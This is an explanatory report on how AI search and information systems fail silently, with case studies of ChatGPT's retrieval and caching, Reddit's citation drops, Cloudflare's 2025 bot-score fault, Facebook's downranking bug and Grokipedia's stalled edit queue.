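# Silent Corruption of AI Information Systems: Changed Dependencies, Damaged Data and Planted Stories

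## How an AI information system produces what its users read

An AI information system is a service that uses AI models to find, rank, summarise or write information for its users. Examples include chatbots with web search, AI summaries above search results, encyclopedias written by a model, and news feeds ordered by a model. These services rely on outside components, called dependencies, such as a search index, a data feed, a software library or a hosted model. Another team or company often runs these components and changes them on its own schedule.

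When a dependency stops working altogether, users tend to get an error message. With other faults, the chatbot still answers in fluent prose with links underneath, even though it has lost a source, read an old copy of a page, or used a planted story. Where these faults can enter depends on how the system produces its answers.

### Training data and retrieved material

A chatbot with web search draws on two bodies of text. Training data is the large collection of text the model learned from before its release. Retrieved material is text the system looks up and gives to the model before it answers, which is called retrieval. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, treat the two as distinct pipelines and point out that the sources a model looks up can differ from those it learned from.

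The web crawlers that collect the text reflect this division. OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, to gather possible training data and another, OAI-SearchBot, to find pages for ChatGPT's search results. A third agent, ChatGPT-User, visits a page when a user's question requires it. A site owner can allow the search crawler and block the training crawler, but if a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

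False information that a model learned in training stays there until the company retrains or corrects the model, but retrieved material can change between two questions asked a minute apart, even if the model stays the same. In both cases, the reader gets one continuous piece of prose.

### One question, step by step

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on some immune cells. Producing the answer takes several steps, each with its own dependencies.

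| Step | What it depends on | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Background queries | The model that rewrites the question; saved memories; rough location | The chatbot company |
| Retrieval | Search indexes, crawlers, scrapers, partner feeds | The chatbot company and its suppliers; publishers can bar crawlers |
| Source ranking | A ranking method and the signals behind it | The chatbot company, or the search engine whose order it inherits |
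| Reading | Short extracts and stored copies of pages | The publisher writes the page; the crawler's operator fixes the copy |
| Generation | The model, the serving software, the processors | The AI company and its hardware or cloud suppliers |
| Caching | Stored copies that many users share | The chatbot company |
| Delivery | The network between service and user | Network companies |

The system first decides whether to search at all. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for its model Claude, Claude searches when a request depends on recent events, prices or other facts that may have changed, and answers directly when the knowledge is stable. MediaPost reported in 2026 that the marketing-data firm Semrush had found the share of ChatGPT sessions with search switched on ranged from 15% to 66.3% over the course of its study.

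When ChatGPT searches, it usually rewrites the user's question into background queries, which it runs while composing the answer. The industry calls these fan-out queries, and Google also uses them for its AI answers. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT first turns a researcher's question into the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reviewing the results, it may send a narrower query, "CHS-114 conference 2025", to a different search provider. Saved memories can also affect the wording, so if a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan ones.

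Much of what outsiders know about the later steps comes from firms that advise websites on their visibility in search, and which therefore have a commercial interest in the subject. For *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), the French consultancy Resoneo captured 1,249 ChatGPT answers in July 2026 and analysed the data stream behind them. Until 21 July, search results in that stream carried a label for their supplier. On free accounts, results for questions about stable facts, local businesses and products came almost entirely from OpenAI's own index, known internally as Labrador. In the paid reasoning mode, about three quarters of the results came from a supplier labelled "bright". Resoneo reran the queries on Google and Bing and found one in three of the "bright" addresses on Google's first page, but only one in twenty on Bing's. It concluded that this supplier scrapes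 Google.

ChatGPT has more suppliers than these. Rudzki, in *ChatGPT built its own search index* (2026), counts at least eight outside providers, including Yelp and Tripadvisor; his employer, Peec AI, sells monitoring of AI search. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale*, an engineering post from June 2026, names ChatGPT among the products that run on Microsoft's retrieval infrastructure. OpenAI has named few of its suppliers. When ChatGPT Search was new, Fortune (2024) reported that the company had confirmed Bing as one supplier and had not released the others. The supplier label disappeared from the data stream on 21 July 2026, so outsiders now have to infer the supplier from the shape of the results. The choice of supplier matters because it is not stable. When Resoneo repeated its prompts, about a third switched suppliers.

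Source ranking then decides which of the retrieved documents reach the model or the user. OpenAI discloses only that it uses "multiple factors". Google builds its AI answers on its ordinary search ranking. Ranking is also tested in live use. In mid-August 2026 Rudzki saw an experiment running in 8% of chats, and its name suggested that it favoured OpenAI's own product index over scraped search results. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude also writes and runs code that discards irrelevant results before they reach the model's working text.

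Resoneo found that ChatGPT receives only a title, an address and roughly 200 characters of text for an ordinary web result. It opened about one page in eighty, nearly always in the paid reasoning mode. For results from OpenAI's own index, the text comes from a crawler's earlier visit to the page, so it can be out of date. Resoneo dated 308 Wikipedia results through OpenAI's developer interface and found that 209 were copies between eight and ninety days old, although volunteers edit some of those articles several times a day. Microsoft's engineers stress that later steps cannot make up for a page the crawler never found.

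At the generation step, the model writes its answer from these extracts and from what it learned in training. A person scanning search results can spot a poor one and skip it, but Microsoft warns that in an AI answer, missing or stale material leads to reasoning errors "rather than degrading gracefully". The links under the answer only partly help readers check it. In ChatGPT's fast mode, 85% of cited addresses appeared nowhere in the search results that Resoneo captured. Some of these came from maps and product cards, and the model seems to have written others from what it learned in training. Generation also depends on serving software and graphics processors. The processors' memory holds the model's intermediate results for each text in the KV cache.

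Caching means keeping a copy to avoid doing the same work twice. Resoneo tested ChatGPT's caching with a web page that showed a new random code at every visit. One account asked for the page, and 22 minutes later a second account in another country asked for it and received the same code. The web server recorded no second visit. ChatGPT serves such a copy for about half an hour without checking it. After that, the next person to ask still gets the old copy, while ChatGPT fetches a new one for whoever asks afterward. Sharing copies of public web pages exposes nobody, but a cache for private material needs a much stricter rule about who can receive whose copy.

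In the last step, the system sends its reply over the network to the user, often through an intermediary such as Cloudflare. Cloudflare is a company that handles traffic between websites and their visitors, filtering out hostile traffic and passing on the rest.

### Silent failure and outage

An outage is a failure that users can see, such as a page that does not load or an error message in place of an answer. A silent failure makes the output wrong, skewed or misdirected while the system reports that it is working normally. The same fault can cause both, as one did at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025.

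Cloudflare gives every visit to its customers' websites a "bot score", an estimate of whether a human or a program is behind it. A machine learning model computes the score from a list of traits, which the company refreshes every few minutes. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that engineers changed the access permissions on a database that morning, and the query that built the list began to return duplicate rows. The list grew from its usual 60 or so traits to more than the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare was then moving its customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The new version crashed and showed visitors error pages. The old version showed no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. On the old version, customers with rules to block bots would have blocked large numbers of legitimate visitors, while customers who didn't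 use the score noticed nothing.

An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors reached customers. Error pages are easy to count, but a score of zero is a valid number, so downstream software will accept it. On the same day, Cloudflare's email filter lost a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses. Mail kept arriving as usual, but the filter became less accurate at detecting spam.

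Developer interfaces can have a milder form of this ambiguity. Anthropic explained in a 2025 edition of its documentation that when a web search fails, for example because the caller has hit a usage limit, the request still returns a success code. The error message is inside the reply, so a program that checks only the code will treat the failed search as successful.

### Causes and effects

Silent failures in AI information systems have three main causes. The first is a changed dependency, where someone alters, replaces or withdraws a component the system relies on, usually for good reasons of their own. The second is data damage, where information the system uses is lost, corrupted or out of date, but no attacker is involved. The third is a poisoned feed, a stream of source material in which someone has planted false or slanted items so that the system will pass them on.

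The effects also come in three forms. The content may be wrong, as when an answer gives last year's officeholder as the present one. The selection may be skewed, so that each statement is accurate but the sources behind the answer favor one side or leave out a group that used to be included. Klonick and DiResta use the term "invisible source skew" for such shifts when they result from companies' routine product decisions. Or there may be cross-user leakage, in which one user's material appears in another user's output, though the text itself may be accurate.

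The same kind of cause can have different effects. An update to a caching library is a changed dependency, and depending on the bug, it could make the system serve outdated pages as current or send one customer's reply to another. A poisoned feed can insert a false claim or crowd out other sources on a topic. One cause can also lead to another. At Cloudflare, a changed permission damaged a data file, which in turn corrupted the scores.

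### An invented example

In an invented example, a news service ranks articles by a score equal to relevance plus 0.5 times reliability. It computes relevance itself and buys reliability ratings from an outside supplier. When the supplier's feed fails, the software fills every missing rating with zero.

| Article | Relevance | Reliability | Normal score | Score after the feed fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
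| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The articles normally rank A, C, B. After the failure they rank B, A, C, with the least reliable article first. B always scored 0.10 higher than A on relevance, the highest of the three, but its poor rating added 0.35 less to its total than A's rating did. Without the ratings, B no longer has that disadvantage. Readers still see a normal-looking list of three headlines. The top score has dropped from 1.15 to 0.80, but only someone who watches the scores would notice.

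A more sensible default than zero would not have preserved the correct order, because when all the ratings are missing, any single value adds the same amount to every article and the ranking depends on relevance alone. If only A's rating is missing, the scores become 0.70 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C, and the most reliable article drops to the bottom.

Now suppose that a chatbot passes the top two articles to its model. The model receives A and C before the failure, and B and A afterwards. The data damage has skewed the selection, and if B contains a false claim, the answer may repeat it.

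### Hidden technical debt

Engineers described this kind of trouble well before chatbots searched the web. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers published *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Ward Cunningham had introduced the metaphor of "technical debt" in 1992 to describe the extra work that building software quickly creates later. The Google engineers argued that machine learning adds its own debts, which are hard to see because they lie in the connections between components rather than in any one piece of code. They estimated that the machine learning itself might be at most 5% of the code in a mature system.

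One of these debts is the unstable data dependency, in which a model takes in a signal from another system and that signal changes over time. Even an improvement to the signal can do harm. If the signal has always been slightly off, the model has adapted to the error, and an unannounced correction will make the model's output worse. Programmers have tools that list which pieces of code rely on which others, but the engineers wrote that such tools were far less common for data.

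A related difficulty is known as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter how the model weighs or uses all the others. In the invented ranking, nobody changed the relevance figures, yet relevance went from being one of two factors to being the only one that counted.

Undeclared consumers are the same problem from the producer's side. When other systems start using a model's output without the knowledge of the team that publishes it, the team can't tell which of them a change will affect. The 2015 paper was mainly concerned with systems inside a single large company, where access controls could reveal such users. But the suppliers behind a chatbot's search are often separate firms, and a website's owner may not know which AI products read it.

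Sculley and colleagues argued from experience and did not count incidents. The tenth rule in Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, an undated guide for engineers at Google and elsewhere, is to watch for silent failures. He considers them more common in machine learning than in other software because a model adjusts to a stale input and its results decay only gradually. He gives the example of Google's app store, Play, which once relied on a table that had not changed for six months. Refreshing the table alone raised the app install rate by 2%.

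The 2015 paper recommended using a frozen copy of an unstable input until someone has checked the new version. It acknowledged that a frozen copy goes stale, which is a more serious problem for a service that people consult about today's news.

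## Source ranking that changes without notice: Reddit in ChatGPT and Facebook's News Feed

Reddit is a discussion site with thousands of forums, called subreddits, where people ask one another about subjects ranging from dishwashers to chemotherapy. It is one of the last large, open collections of text written mostly by humans, and OpenAI and Google each pay to license its data. Klonick and DiResta cite reports of $60 million to $70 million per deal. Reddit's share of the links in ChatGPT's answers fell by about 80% or more twice in eleven months, both times without notice from OpenAI.

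That share, called citation share, is the percentage of all citations in a sample of AI answers that point to one website. Firms that advise companies on their visibility in chatbots estimate it by sending ChatGPT large sets of prompts every day and counting the links in the answers.

### September 2025: one fall, several sizes

Klonick and DiResta estimate that the first fall took Reddit from roughly 10% of ChatGPT's citations to about 2%. Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) gives much larger numbers. It followed more than 230,000 prompts for thirteen weeks and found Reddit in close to 60% of ChatGPT's answers in early August, but in only about 10% by mid-September. *Reddit’s AI Visibility Drop-Off* (2025), by the marketing agency NP Digital, used 75,000 prompts and found much lower levels throughout.

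| Source of the figures | What they count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klonick and DiResta | Share of all citations | About 10% | About 2% |
| Semrush | Share of answers that cite Reddit | Close to 60% (early August) | About 10% (mid-September) |
| NP Digital | Share of answers that cite Reddit | About 8% (early September) | Under 2% (after 15 September) |

The top two rows may describe nearly the same event in different units. If an answer has seven citations and each has a 10% chance of pointing to Reddit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If each citation's chance drops to 2%, the chance that at least one points to Reddit drops to 13%.

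NP Digital counted answers, as Semrush did, so a difference in units can't explain its figures. The choice of prompts probably matters, since a question about the best running shoes is more likely to lead to Reddit than one about tax law. The starting date also matters, because Semrush's high point came a month earlier. The way a tracker reaches the chatbot matters too. *AI Chatbots Cite Reddit 17-44% of the Time in Browsers* describes Anthony Lee's study of 120 product questions, which found no Reddit citations when he used the developer interfaces of ChatGPT and Perplexity, a rival answer engine. All the trackers show Reddit citations moving in the same direction, but none gives their true level.

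Investors learned of the fall in citations about two weeks late, from the trackers. Reddit's share price dropped 14.4% between 26 September and 2 October, according to *Decoding Google's Role in Reddit’s Recent ChatGPT Citation Dip* (2025), an article published by the software-review site G2 and written by Kevin Indig, one of its advisers.

### How a Google setting could have reached ChatGPT

Indig's explanation is that Google removed a search setting. Until about 10 September 2025, anyone could add "num=100" to the address of a Google search and get 100 results on one page instead of ten. Companies that copy Google's results and sell them relied on this setting, and OpenAI reportedly bought data from some of them. Without it, collecting 100 results took ten requests instead of one, and most suppliers settled for the top 10 or 20. Reddit threads often rank lower than that. The search-data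 firm Ahrefs found that Reddit ranks outside the top 20 for 57.8% of the search terms for which it appears in Google. Once the suppliers stopped collecting these threads, ChatGPT could not get them by that route and so could not cite them.

If Indig's account is right, a change Google made to its own product affected OpenAI's chatbot through a data supplier, and this in turn affected Reddit's share price. He presented it as a suspicion and noted that neither Google nor OpenAI had confirmed a change aimed at Reddit. The route is plausible, since Resoneo's later captures pointed to a ChatGPT supplier that scrapes Google.

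Semrush doubted that the setting was enough to explain the drop. By its count, Reddit ranks in Google for about 263 million search terms, and only 34% of those rankings fall between positions 21 and 100. If ChatGPT had lost that part of Reddit, a 10% citation share would have dropped to about 6.6%. With Ahrefs' higher figure, it would have dropped to 4.2%, still twice the level that Klonick and DiResta report. These estimates are rough because they give every search term equal weight, and outsiders don't know how Reddit ranked for the queries ChatGPT was sending.

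Wikipedia offers a better test of whether the Google setting was the cause. It usually ranks near the top of Google, so a supplier that stopped at the twentieth result would still have collected it. Semrush found that Wikipedia also fell, from roughly 55% of ChatGPT's answers to less than 20%, while its presence in Google's AI Mode and Perplexity held steady. In data Indig had from another tracker, Profound, Wikipedia rose as Reddit fell, which he took as a sign that it had filled the gap. The two findings can't both be true of ChatGPT as a whole. If Semrush is right, the Google setting was at most part of the cause. Sergei Rogulin, who leads Semrush's work on AI visibility, believes that OpenAI was mainly trying to rely less on a few heavily cited sites. Semrush published its sample and method in more detail, which favors his explanation, but the Google change and a change at OpenAI could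 also have coincided.

The search consultant Mohanadasan wrote in *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* that Reddit's share later recovered. Hello Partner, a marketing trade publication, reported that at one point in 2026 Reddit was the most-cited domain across ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI products in Semrush's data.

### August 2026: two steps, six days apart

The tracking firm Promptwatch reported the second fall on 18 August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* reports Promptwatch's figures and a change the firm had noticed in ChatGPT's background queries.

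| Date in 2026 | Reddit's citation share | Background queries limited to one website |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July to 7 August | 3.83% on average | 0.37% just before the change |
| 8 August | Slips from the high 3s to the mid 2s | 16.8% |
| 14 August | Falls below 1% | No further jump |
| 14 to 17 August | 0.52% on average | Still about 16% to 17% |

A query limited to one website contains the operator "site:" and the site's address. Mohanadasan explains that such queries could hurt Reddit, because an open search for the best running shoes can return a Reddit thread alongside magazines and shops, but if ChatGPT searches only runnersworld.com, Reddit can't appear.

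Promptwatch's averages suggest that this effect was small. ChatGPT had been sending about 1.08 background queries per answer, nearly all of them to the open web. From 8 August it sent 1.83, of which 16.8% named a site, leaving about 1.52 open queries per answer. Reddit therefore had more open searches to appear in, although their wording may have changed too. The share of single-site queries had also been level for six days when the second, sharper fall came on 14 August, so Search Engine Journal concluded that the query change might explain the first dip but not the second by itself. Promptwatch offered no explanation for the second.

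Other firms disagree about whether the queries changed. Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* reports that single-site queries jumped from 0.2% to 18% on the same day. But the search-marketing firm Dejan captured 196,692 OpenAI queries and found the single-site operator in only 0.14% of those from August, with no change on the 8th. Dejan suspects that ChatGPT's use of the operator depends on the style of the prompt.

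OpenAI came closest to announcing the change in a notice on 6 August, when it promised paying users that an updated model would be "more reliable with facts" and more focused. The programmer Simon Willison linked this notice to the change in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* (Willison, 2026). He also checked leaked copies of ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, and found no rule against Reddit.

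Promptwatch warned that its own data collection might be at fault. Its co-founder Klaas Foppen, quoted in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*, asked readers to treat the size of the drop as provisional. A second tracker has since also found a drop, which makes a simple error less likely. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations in three industries fell from 1.94% on 9 August to 0.21% on 16 August. The first of those dates was already after the query change.

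Brandlight also put the same questions to a frozen version of an AI engine, which no update could affect, and the number of citations changed by only 3.3%. ChatGPT's total citations rose by 64.5% that week. The extra links to other sites alone would have reduced Reddit's share only to about 1.2%, but the number of Reddit links also fell, from 1,408 to 270. Both trackers could still have missed Reddit links if ChatGPT had changed how it displays them, though they would have had to miss those while still counting links to other sites. Brandlight, too, called the exact size of the drop provisional.

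Reddit's share before the fall is less certain than the fall itself. 97th Floor's *ChatGPT's Reddit Citations Just Fell 86%. Here's Why You Shouldn't Panic* (2026) points out that Ahrefs put the earlier share at 16.7%, more than four times Promptwatch's figure.

### What the companies said, and whether Reddit was blocked

OpenAI did not answer questions for Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Backing Away From Reddit as Reddit Tries to Become OpenAI?*. The marketing agency Something Inc. later wrote in *The internet's most-cited source vanished from ChatGPT in four days* that OpenAI had told unnamed reporters that it sets no fixed level of visibility for any site and still cites Reddit. Both statements would be true even if Reddit's share were 0.52%. Reddit told Axios that the drop had "no meaningful impact" on its business because chatbots send it little traffic.

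Sites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what to avoid. Bernstein (2026), the same agency's managing partner, wrote in *ChatGPT citation sources changed* that a block in this file had been confirmed as the mechanism around 20 August. He did not say who confirmed it, and neither company's reported replies mention a block. CJR, the journalism review, reported that Reddit had already been turning away most crawlers for some time while licensing its data to OpenAI. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI also says that robots.txt may not apply when ChatGPT fetches a page at a user's request.

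Reddit's text was still reaching ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool. I Read the New Language It Speaks*, the consultant Mohanadasan describes asking ChatGPT for the best live-chat software on 20 August and reading the data that passed through his browser. Of the 221 results the system retrieved, 84 were extracts from Reddit threads, but the answer cited only software vendors' pages. The extracts could have come through the license or a data supplier, so the data he read doesn't rule out a block on OpenAI's own crawler.

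Another question on the same account had the opposite result. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT searched a single subreddit by name and gave it six of the answer's eight citations. The two captures show that OpenAI had not shut Reddit out altogether, but two captures from one account are too few to tell how common either pattern is.

Citation share therefore measures which sources ChatGPT credits, and these may differ from the sources that shaped its answer. Ahrefs had already found that ChatGPT cited pages from one dedicated Reddit source only 1.93% of the time after retrieving them, according to Search Engine Journal. Mohanadasan believes that the uncited threads still influence ChatGPT's verdicts on products, but he accepts that they may have no effect. If they do influence the verdicts, readers no longer have the links they would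 need to check them.

On 28 August Klonick and DiResta wrote that the share had stayed below 1%, and no published data has since confirmed a recovery like the earlier one. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit's autumn results showed search referrals falling by over a million a week in October. Those referrals are visits to Reddit from search, so they don't establish whether its share of the links in ChatGPT's answers recovered.

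### What one answer can reveal

Users might not notice a fall of 86%, because most answers probably didn't cite Reddit in the first place. If we again assume that an answer has seven independent citations, the chance that none of them pointed to Reddit rose from (1 − 0.0383)⁷, or 76%, to (1 − 0.0052)⁷, or 96%.

| What someone examines | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| One answer: chance of no Reddit link | 76% | 96% |
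| Ten answers: chance of no Reddit link in any of them | 6.5% | 69% |
| 10,000 citations: expected number of Reddit links | 383, plus or minus 19 | 52 |

Most answers had no Reddit link even before the fall, so a single answer without one is very weak evidence of the change. A user who thought the change was 50% likely to have happened should raise that only to 56% after seeing such an answer. Ten in a row would be real evidence, but the user would have to check the links in every answer, remember the results and know what share of answers to expect to link to Reddit.

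A monitor that collects 10,000 citations can distinguish a real drop from chance far more easily. The "plus or minus 19" is one standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation, so a count of 52 is about 17 standard deviations below 383.

Real citations are not independent, because Reddit links come in clusters, as in the answer where six of the eight citations were to Reddit. In the extreme case, either all seven citations in an answer point to Reddit or none do. The chance of an answer without Reddit then rises from 96.2%, the figure for independent citations, to 99.5%, which makes a single answer even less informative. The monitor's standard deviation grows from 19 to about 51, but the count is still more than six standard deviations below its expected value.

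### Invisible source skew and the case for editing

Klonick and DiResta use Reddit's two falls to illustrate invisible source skew, the shifts that result from companies' routine product decisions. Such a decision may make commercial sense and involve no bad intent, but it changes what hundreds of millions of people read, and they can't see or contest the change. Newspapers and libraries also select what people read, but their readers can usually tell who made the selection.

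They describe two other ways to reach the same result. A reference work can stop updating while other systems go on citing it, as happened with the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia. A developer can also acquire training data that nobody else has. In August 2026 Google bid $10 million and won an auction for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails. The sale was not yet final when they wrote. Healthy companies don't sell such records, so what models learn about how businesses work may come disproportionately from ones that failed.

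One reply is that choosing among sources is ordinary editing, and that a new choice can be an improvement. Marketers had been posting on Reddit to get their clients into AI answers. Rogulin thinks the 2025 change made ChatGPT harder to manipulate, and Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* presents single-site searches as a way to reduce spam. Reddit is also an uneven source. According to Gizmodo, a Reddit post led Google's AI search to recommend glue for keeping cheese on pizza.

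The word "skew" also implies that Reddit has a correct share of citations, but nobody has established what that share is. Reddit's citations had risen steeply in the summer of 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic*. Semrush found that before September 2025, ChatGPT cited Reddit and Wikipedia about five times as often as the next site. One could fairly call that earlier level the skew and the later fall a correction.

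Whether the answers improved probably depends on the question. Bernstein cites a comparison by the consultant Ira Bodnar in which help centers and product documentation went from about 2% of ChatGPT's cited sources to 32%. A vendor's own page is a good source for a product's price but a poor one for whether customers regret buying it. Bernstein also cites the tracking firm Petra Labs, which found that ChatGPT kept mentioning brands about as often as before. This weakens the claim that the change altered what people were told, at least about products. But these trackers counted links and brand names and did not check the answers for accuracy.

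The editing defense is therefore a good answer to anyone who assumes that Reddit's fall did harm. It is less effective against Klonick and DiResta, who accept that such decisions can be reasonable but object that outsiders cannot examine them. A company could answer that publishing its ranking rules would help spammers. Facebook officials have given much the same reason for saying little about how they demote posts. Facebook also had its own ranking failure, which was plainly a fault.

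### Facebook's ranking failure, October 2021 to March 2022

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts with software that predicts what each user will engage with. Facebook deletes posts that break its rules. It demotes, or "downranks", posts that come close to breaking them or that its AI systems identify as possible violations. Demoted posts stay up but are shown to fewer people. Facebook also demotes accounts that outside fact-checkers have repeatedly flagged for misinformation.

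In October 2021 Facebook's engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the feed. The system was distributing posts from flagged accounts instead of suppressing them, which raised the accounts' views by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause at first, and the surge faded after a few weeks but kept returning until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. About three weeks later, The Verge made the fault public in *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on an internal report it had obtained.

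According to the internal documents, the fault had entered the software in 2019 but had no noticeable effect for two years. While it was active, the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which Facebook had just promised to stop recommending after the invasion of Ukraine. The engineers called the fault a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks".

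Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the bug but disputed its importance. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said the company had detected inconsistencies in downranking on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics and did not affect the system that deletes posts. He later said that only a "very small" number of posts are eligible for demotion, but *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) noted that he gave no data to support this.

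The engineers' figures and Meta's reply are compatible. The figure of "half of all views" counts views exposed to a risk, which were not necessarily views of harmful posts. The 30% is a relative increase for one group of accounts, so its importance depends on the share of views those accounts supplied before the rise, which Meta knew but did not publish. If they supplied one view in a thousand, a 30% rise would make it 1.3 in a thousand, but if they supplied one in twenty, the same rise would be serious.

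### Who could see the change, and who could explain it

Anyone can send prompts to ChatGPT and count the links to Reddit, so Promptwatch was able to report the August fall within four days of the sharper drop. But trackers such as Promptwatch could not see the ranking method, the suppliers' contracts or OpenAI's reasons, and their theories about the cause remain unproven.

Facebook's staff had the measurements, but they too went five months without an explanation. Users had neither. Outsiders had little to count, because each user's feed is different and a post that has escaped demotion looks like any other. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, asked The Verge "How would we even know?" about such accidents, though he accepted that bugs are inevitable in a system of that size.

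Facebook's engineers knew that flagged accounts were supposed to lose views, so when those accounts gained views, the engineers could tell that something had broken before they found the cause. The firms tracking Reddit had no such standard, because ChatGPT has no published target for Reddit links. A bug, a licensing decision or a successful attempt to remove spam could each produce a fall from 383 links to 52.

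## An encyclopedia that stopped updating: Grokipedia in 2026

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, keeps a public log of suggested edits for each article, whereas outsiders who tried to explain Reddit's fall had no record of OpenAI's decisions. In the summer of 2026, two researchers used Grokipedia's logs to show that the site had made no decisions on edits since late April. It had announced nothing and was still online and inviting corrections from readers.

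The halt was both a case of invisible source skew and a form of data damage called staleness, in which text becomes wrong because it isn't updated as the world changes. For example, an article that described the rocket company SpaceX as privately owned would have been correct in April 2026 but out of date after 12 June, when the company first sold shares to the public.

### How Grok wrote and edited the articles

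Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. According to EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, Musk said he had asked xAI to have its chatbot, Grok, go through Wikipedia's top million articles, correct mistakes and add context. By August 2026, Grokipedia had more than six million articles, according to its home page.

Readers can suggest changes to articles but can't edit them directly. They highlight a passage and fill in a form, and Grok reviews the suggestion and decides whether to accept it. The log labels each suggestion "in review", then "approved" or "rejected", and "implemented" once the change is in the article. A contributor to Prospect found that Grok had invented a subtitle for their first book. The writer could submit the correct subtitle with a citation, but only Grok could change the article.

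The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected these decisions from a live feed on the site. In the first months, the median suggestion got an answer in about three minutes. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok also submitted suggestions, which eventually made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. In one case, it proposed adding that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had refused a Fox News interview, then rejected the addition as too minor.

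### From one unanswered edit to 34,519 pages

DiResta and Robertson (2026) began the investigation reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* after one of them noticed edits that had been in review for more than six weeks. They first suspected that Grok was avoiding sensitive topics. To test this, they suggested adding SpaceX's share sale, which was well documented and undisputed, to the company's article. Other readers had proposed the same change, some the day after the sale, and were still waiting.

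A single article could not show that the whole site had stopped updating, so the researchers turned to the most-read pages, where they expected any activity to appear first. Grokipedia does not publish a ranking of its pages, but its search box suggests the most-viewed pages whose titles contain the word a visitor types. The researchers entered the 10,000 most common title words and, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, collected 301,035 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, with 225,496 suggested edits in total.

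None of those suggestions had a decision dated within the previous three months. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 edits on 24 April, the day readers sent them, and left every later one in review. The researchers found the same pattern on the largest political entries and on the page of a second-division football club, so Grok was probably not avoiding certain topics. A flood of junk is also a poor explanation, because about 97% of the suggestions were tagged as factual updates, and Grok had approved 76.5% of those with that tag before the halt. The tag doesn't prove that a suggestion was correct, but the approvals show that the process was working before the halt.

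The researchers counted 13,002 suggestions stuck in review. After April, readers sent an average of 216 a week, or about 3,000 by early August. Unless the two figures cover different sets of edits, roughly 10,000 of the stuck suggestions were sent before the halt. Grok may already have been leaving some suggestions undecided then, while answering most within minutes.

Even with the queue frozen, Grok could still have been revising articles out of sight. To check, DiResta and Robertson used the Wayback Machine, an archive of dated copies of web pages. It held copies of about 480 Grokipedia pages from both before and after 24 April, and none showed a change in the body text. If Grok had changed 1% of all articles, a random sample of 480 would have had a less than 1% chance of missing every change. The sample was not random, because web archives tend to favor well-known pages, so the evidence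 is strong for popular articles and weaker for the millions that hardly anyone visits.

The process stopped in stages. The date in the second row of this table comes from PPC Land, and the other dates come from DiResta and Robertson.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped |
|---|---|
| Between 12 January and 5 March | The live feed of edits across the site |
| After 22 March | The addition of approved edits to articles |
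| March to mid-April | Suggestions from Grok's own accounts, 57.8% of the total |
| After 25 April | Decisions on suggestions |

This order suggests a cause inside xAI, because Grok's own accounts became inactive before the readers' queue did. It also means that Grok spent about five weeks approving edits that never reached the articles. PPC Land puts the number at 8,658. Readers who suggested these edits would have seen the word "approved" and had little reason to check further. The archive comparison can't show when the articles stopped changing, because it used 24 April as its dividing line and the last changes may have come earlier.

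Frequent contributors noticed the halt before the researchers published. In mid-June one of them complained that reviews had been stuck for more than 50 days. He wrote that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but had no news about it. Thirteen contributors had sent 42.6% of all the suggestions that came from humans, so they had more reason than most to watch the queue.

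### Accepted edits relabelled as rejected

The logs had a second fault, which was that they showed some approved suggestions as rejected. It dated from a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia around 14 March. Each suggestion is tied to the passage its author highlighted. Suppose a reader highlights "the film opened in 1974" and proposes 1975, Grok accepts, and the rewrite then turns the sentence into "Released in 1975, the film was a success." The software can't find the highlighted passage, so it changes the suggestion's label from "approved" to "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found", even though the correction is still in the article.

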